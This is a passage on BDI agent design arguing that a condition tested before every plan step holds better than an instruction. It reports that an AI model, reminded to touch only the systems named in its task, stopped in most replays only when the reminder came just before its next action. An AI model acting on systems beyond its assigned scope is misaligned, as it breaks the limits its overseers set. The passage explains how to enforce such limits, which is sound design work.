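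Another advantage of a programmed condition is that it doesn't weaken as a task goes on, as an instruction can. When Anthropic reminded Claude Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task, the model stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier. A BDI plan that tests `isolated` before every step applies the same test however many steps it runs. A plan that tests it only at the start would have the same fault as the shopping plan.
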